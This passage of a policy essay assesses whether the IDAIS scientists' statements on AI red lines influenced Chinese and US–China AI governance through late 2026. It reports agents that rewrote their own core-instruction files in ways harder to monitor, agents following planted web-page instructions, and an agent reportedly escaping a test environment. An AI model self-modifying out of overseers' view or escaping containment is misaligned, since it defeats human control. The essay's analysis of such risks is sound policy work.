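Their account of biology makes it harder to argue that the weapons line is still some way off. They wrote that frontier systems outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to pathogen design, and that controlled studies show "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with internet access alone. That is close to the wording of the Beijing ban. Writing a protocol falls short of making a weapon, and the London signatories did not say that any system had crossed a line. But if their evidence is right, the best models are at least very close to this one, and whether they have crossed it depends on what counts as "substantially".

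The London text does not contain the phrase "red line". For cyberattacks, its signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises. The delay, which need not be permanent, would give defenders early access to a model so that they could fix weaknesses before everyone else got it. For biology, the signatories asked for limits on who can use the most dangerous capabilities, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and graded oversight like that for biological laboratories. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter hazardous material out of the training data, which may work better than teaching a model to refuse. They mentioned loss of control only as a later risk, for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

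This is a fairly practical retreat from prohibition. Once several companies have built a capability, banning it is of little use, but a delay can still reduce the damage.

The Beijing signatories' red line on replication also covers self-improvement. Shanghai AI Lab cited a 2025 estimate, based on tracking by the evaluator METR, that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. In April 2026, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems complete in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. A system would need such coding skill to improve itself, but that skill does not show that any system can manage the whole process without human approval and assistance.

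Some agents can already change themselves in a limited way. For its February 2026 report, Shanghai AI Lab let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents running on the more advanced models rewrote the file that holds their core instructions, but did not change the models themselves. This did no visible harm. When the lab gave one agent's rewritten file to four models, all four followed malicious instructions planted in web pages less often. But the agents stored what they had learned in six different formats, which the lab concluded makes such changes considerably harder to monitor.

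## Whether statements by scientists influence governments

Even if scientists could test for every red line, only governments could force developers to respect one. Defenders of the dialogues think that private experts can help make official agreements possible, and that the signatures of leading Chinese scientists show real concern in China about extreme risks. Sceptics answer that the statements aren't binding and that the signatories don't make policy. They also doubt that a Chinese scientist's public statement reveals much, since the Communist Party limits what people there can say.

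### Influence and similar wording

The hope that scientists' statements will influence governments rests largely on the history of nuclear weapons. Guest and colleagues noted that international networks of experts seem to have helped bring about arms control, and thought AI dialogues could be a "stepping stone" towards treaties or a global regulator. Participants might come to trust one another, or work out details that diplomats could use later.

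The organisers of the Beijing dialogue got senior officials to attend and reported that the officials were enthusiastic. This shows that the organisers had access to government. But officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything, and nobody has identified a decision that any of them took because of the statement.

In its 2025 report, the ITU made the stronger claim that dialogues such as Oxford and Beijing "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". It did not name any negotiations, and the only source it cited for the claim is a 2025 paper on promising topics for US–China dialogues. The obvious candidate, which the ITU mentions separately, is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. But none of the five Beijing red lines concerns who decides to launch a weapon, so if IDAIS influenced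 that agreement, it did not supply the content.

Much better evidence comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. It describes how a small group of well-connected experts created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The four people it singles out had all signed at least one IDAIS statement. They are Andrew Yao, a founder of the dialogues; Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council who signed the same two statements as Yang; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

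Parts of CnAISDA's launch document resemble an IDAIS text. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. It also says the international community should be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models", much as the Beijing signatories had wanted governments to do. The same people are behind both efforts, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Chinese version is weaker because it calls for early warning but does not mention thresholds.

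This still does not show that IDAIS changed government policy. Singer and colleagues give a lot of weight to other causes, especially the Bletchley summit of November 2023, to which Britain invited China, and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced there. They also thought the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. In a follow-up article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". At that point it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

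Foreign ideas have also reached Chinese companies through an official summit. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that closely resemble those developers made at the Seoul AI summit earlier that year. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the original Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

Similar wording is weak evidence of influence when nobody has shown a link. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 Chinese standard that tells providers to be cautious with models able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". This is close to two of the Beijing red lines, but the standard's drafters may simply have read the same research as the signatories.

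Official language can also predate the dialogues. In July 2026, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to a list of encouraging statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The same demand appears in ethical norms that China's Ministry of Science and Technology published in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. Xue chaired the advisory body responsible for those norms. When IDAIS and the Chinese government use the same words, this may be because the same people advised on both.

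The dialogues have had a clearer influence outside government. Shanghai AI Lab adopted the Venice early-warning threshold as its "yellow line", and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite the Beijing statement as a precedent.

### How to read a signature from China

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay about three senior researchers, says that savvy people in China rarely contradict the party and that some prominent figures repeat messages they have been told to promote. But it also says that experts have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has not settled on a view. The author suspects that some experts talk about safety to look like farsighted members of a global elite, and considers this more likely when they came to the subject recently and have little of substance to say about it.

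The essay rejects the idea that such talk is a show for foreigners, because most of its examples are in Chinese and had Chinese audiences. This argument is weaker for IDAIS, whose statements are at least partly meant for foreign readers. Without any known comment from Yang, his signature alone is weak evidence of what he believes. His years of technical research on alignment are better evidence, because that would be a lot of work to do just for appearances.

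A scientist can sign a statement sincerely and later change their mind, and the signature does not bind their institution. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and signed the Beijing statement a year later. By mid-2025 he was arguing for stronger defences rather than slower development. He has also called for as much investment in handling AI's risks as in AI itself, but according to Logogram, BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research.

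Scientists' ties to the state can make their signatures more useful because officials have more reason to listen to them, even if they are less free to speak openly. Guest and colleagues pointed out that Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences also had closer government connections than the Americans did. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main conduits for policy ideas in China.

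Guest and colleagues also worried that dialogues could backfire. Officials might see a meeting as an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy, and critics might accuse participants of helping an adversary. Either reaction would reduce the influence of the scientists who care most about safety. Participants might also pick up ideas for building more powerful systems. Nobody has shown that IDAIS caused any of these harms.

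In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) objects that experts may agree while their governments do not. Dong wrote that experts "sign declarations, then watch the world return to fierce competition". Dong's explanation is that no neutral list of AI risks exists, and whoever defines the main risk gains power over the response. For instance, talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling it. China's preferred description of AI safety as a "global public good" implies that a few countries should not monopolise the rules.

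The Venice signatories used the same phrase in the title of their statement, but to argue for shared safety research and checks on developers. A government could endorse that title while rejecting most of the statement.

Dong concludes that a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and would rather let different approaches to governance compete. That may be fine for algorithmic discrimination or jobs, where countries can tolerate one another's choices. But it is a poor way to govern a model that can copy itself across borders, because everyone's safety then depends on the country with the weakest rules.

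### What governments have agreed to

The Beijing and Venice signatories asked governments to forbid certain behaviours, check compliance and impose duties on developers. The table compares these requests with the Global Call, which is a private appeal, and with the main official steps up to early December 2026.

| Step | Red line | Means of verification | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi agreement, November 2024 | Yes, on control of nuclear weapons | None announced | None; a political commitment |
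| Global Call, September 2025 | Examples only | Proposes an independent body | None; asks governments for a treaty |
| World AI Conference chair's statement, July 2026 | None; an undefined "bottom line" | None | None |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None | None | No stated duty to report incidents |
| Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen, November 2026 | One, on military use, according to a US official | None explained | None published |

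The more than 300 prominent signatories of the Global Call want governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers leave it to scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. Their detailed plan is much less ambitious than that goal, as some states would only initiate a resolution in the UN General Assembly or issue a joint statement launching treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

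In its first six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries and engaged diplomats from more than twenty. Participants at every workshop raised the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so there may be more agreement on what matters than Dong allows. The organisers hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, but in their own account of that summit they mention only a workshop. As of early December, with very little time left, no intergovernmental agreement of the kind they asked for is known.

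The chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 came fairly close to the signatories' language. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces its call to "secure the bottom line of security" and keep AI under human control. The statement also supports global emergency response mechanisms, which resemble the joint contingency plan requested in Venice. But it does not define the bottom line or specify who would check that developers stay above it.

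The conference also hosted the signing of an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The organization's main purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI, so it is not the safety body that the Venice signatories wanted.

The United States and China have moved closer to what the signatories wanted in one respect, by agreeing to talk about AI. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that a first round had just taken place, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Xi then visited Washington that month, and the two governments agreed on a formal AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for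 communicating about AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The incident channel is the closest match on the list to a Venice request, the one for incident reporting between countries. There is now supposed to be someone to call in an emergency, but the published text does not oblige either country to answer. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and it is unclear whether it took place.

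It would be hard to attribute the channel to scientists' statements. By September, several incidents involving AI agents had occurred, including one in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the announcement also followed weeks in which prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation. The signatories may have helped by having a proposal ready, but no published evidence shows that the negotiators used it.

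Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. They still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". Neither government has published a list of the guardrails.

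US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the one specific commitment, saying Trump and Xi agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). This is a red line, but it limits how armed forces use AI, which the Beijing list does not cover. The word "major" is also as vague as any wording in the Beijing statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

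Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, first published in English by *Foreign Policy*, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao (2026) had advised against new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xiao named IDAIS among the expert groups already discussing issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and concluded that the main obstacles were "less technical than political". The record of 2026 mostly supports this conclusion. Scientists had offered governments detailed proposals two years earlier, but the two leaders still settled for guardrails that nobody has described. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

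### Yang's influence

No known source links any policy to Yang. The best-documented route from IDAIS to Chinese policy is through Yao, Xue and Fu, and through Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number CnAISDA uses. Yang works at Peking University, and none of his known posts is comparable to Xue's role as an adviser to the State Council. BAAI, where Yang has been a chief scientist, belongs to CnAISDA and signed the Global Call as an organisation, but neither fact shows that he was involved.

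If Yang has influenced policy, it was probably through his research. Singer and colleagues cite comprehensive surveys of alignment by Chinese scientists as a sign that the discussion in China had begun to include catastrophic risks by 2023. Yang co-wrote a survey of this kind, and it may have made the subject more respectable for the people who later raised it with the government.
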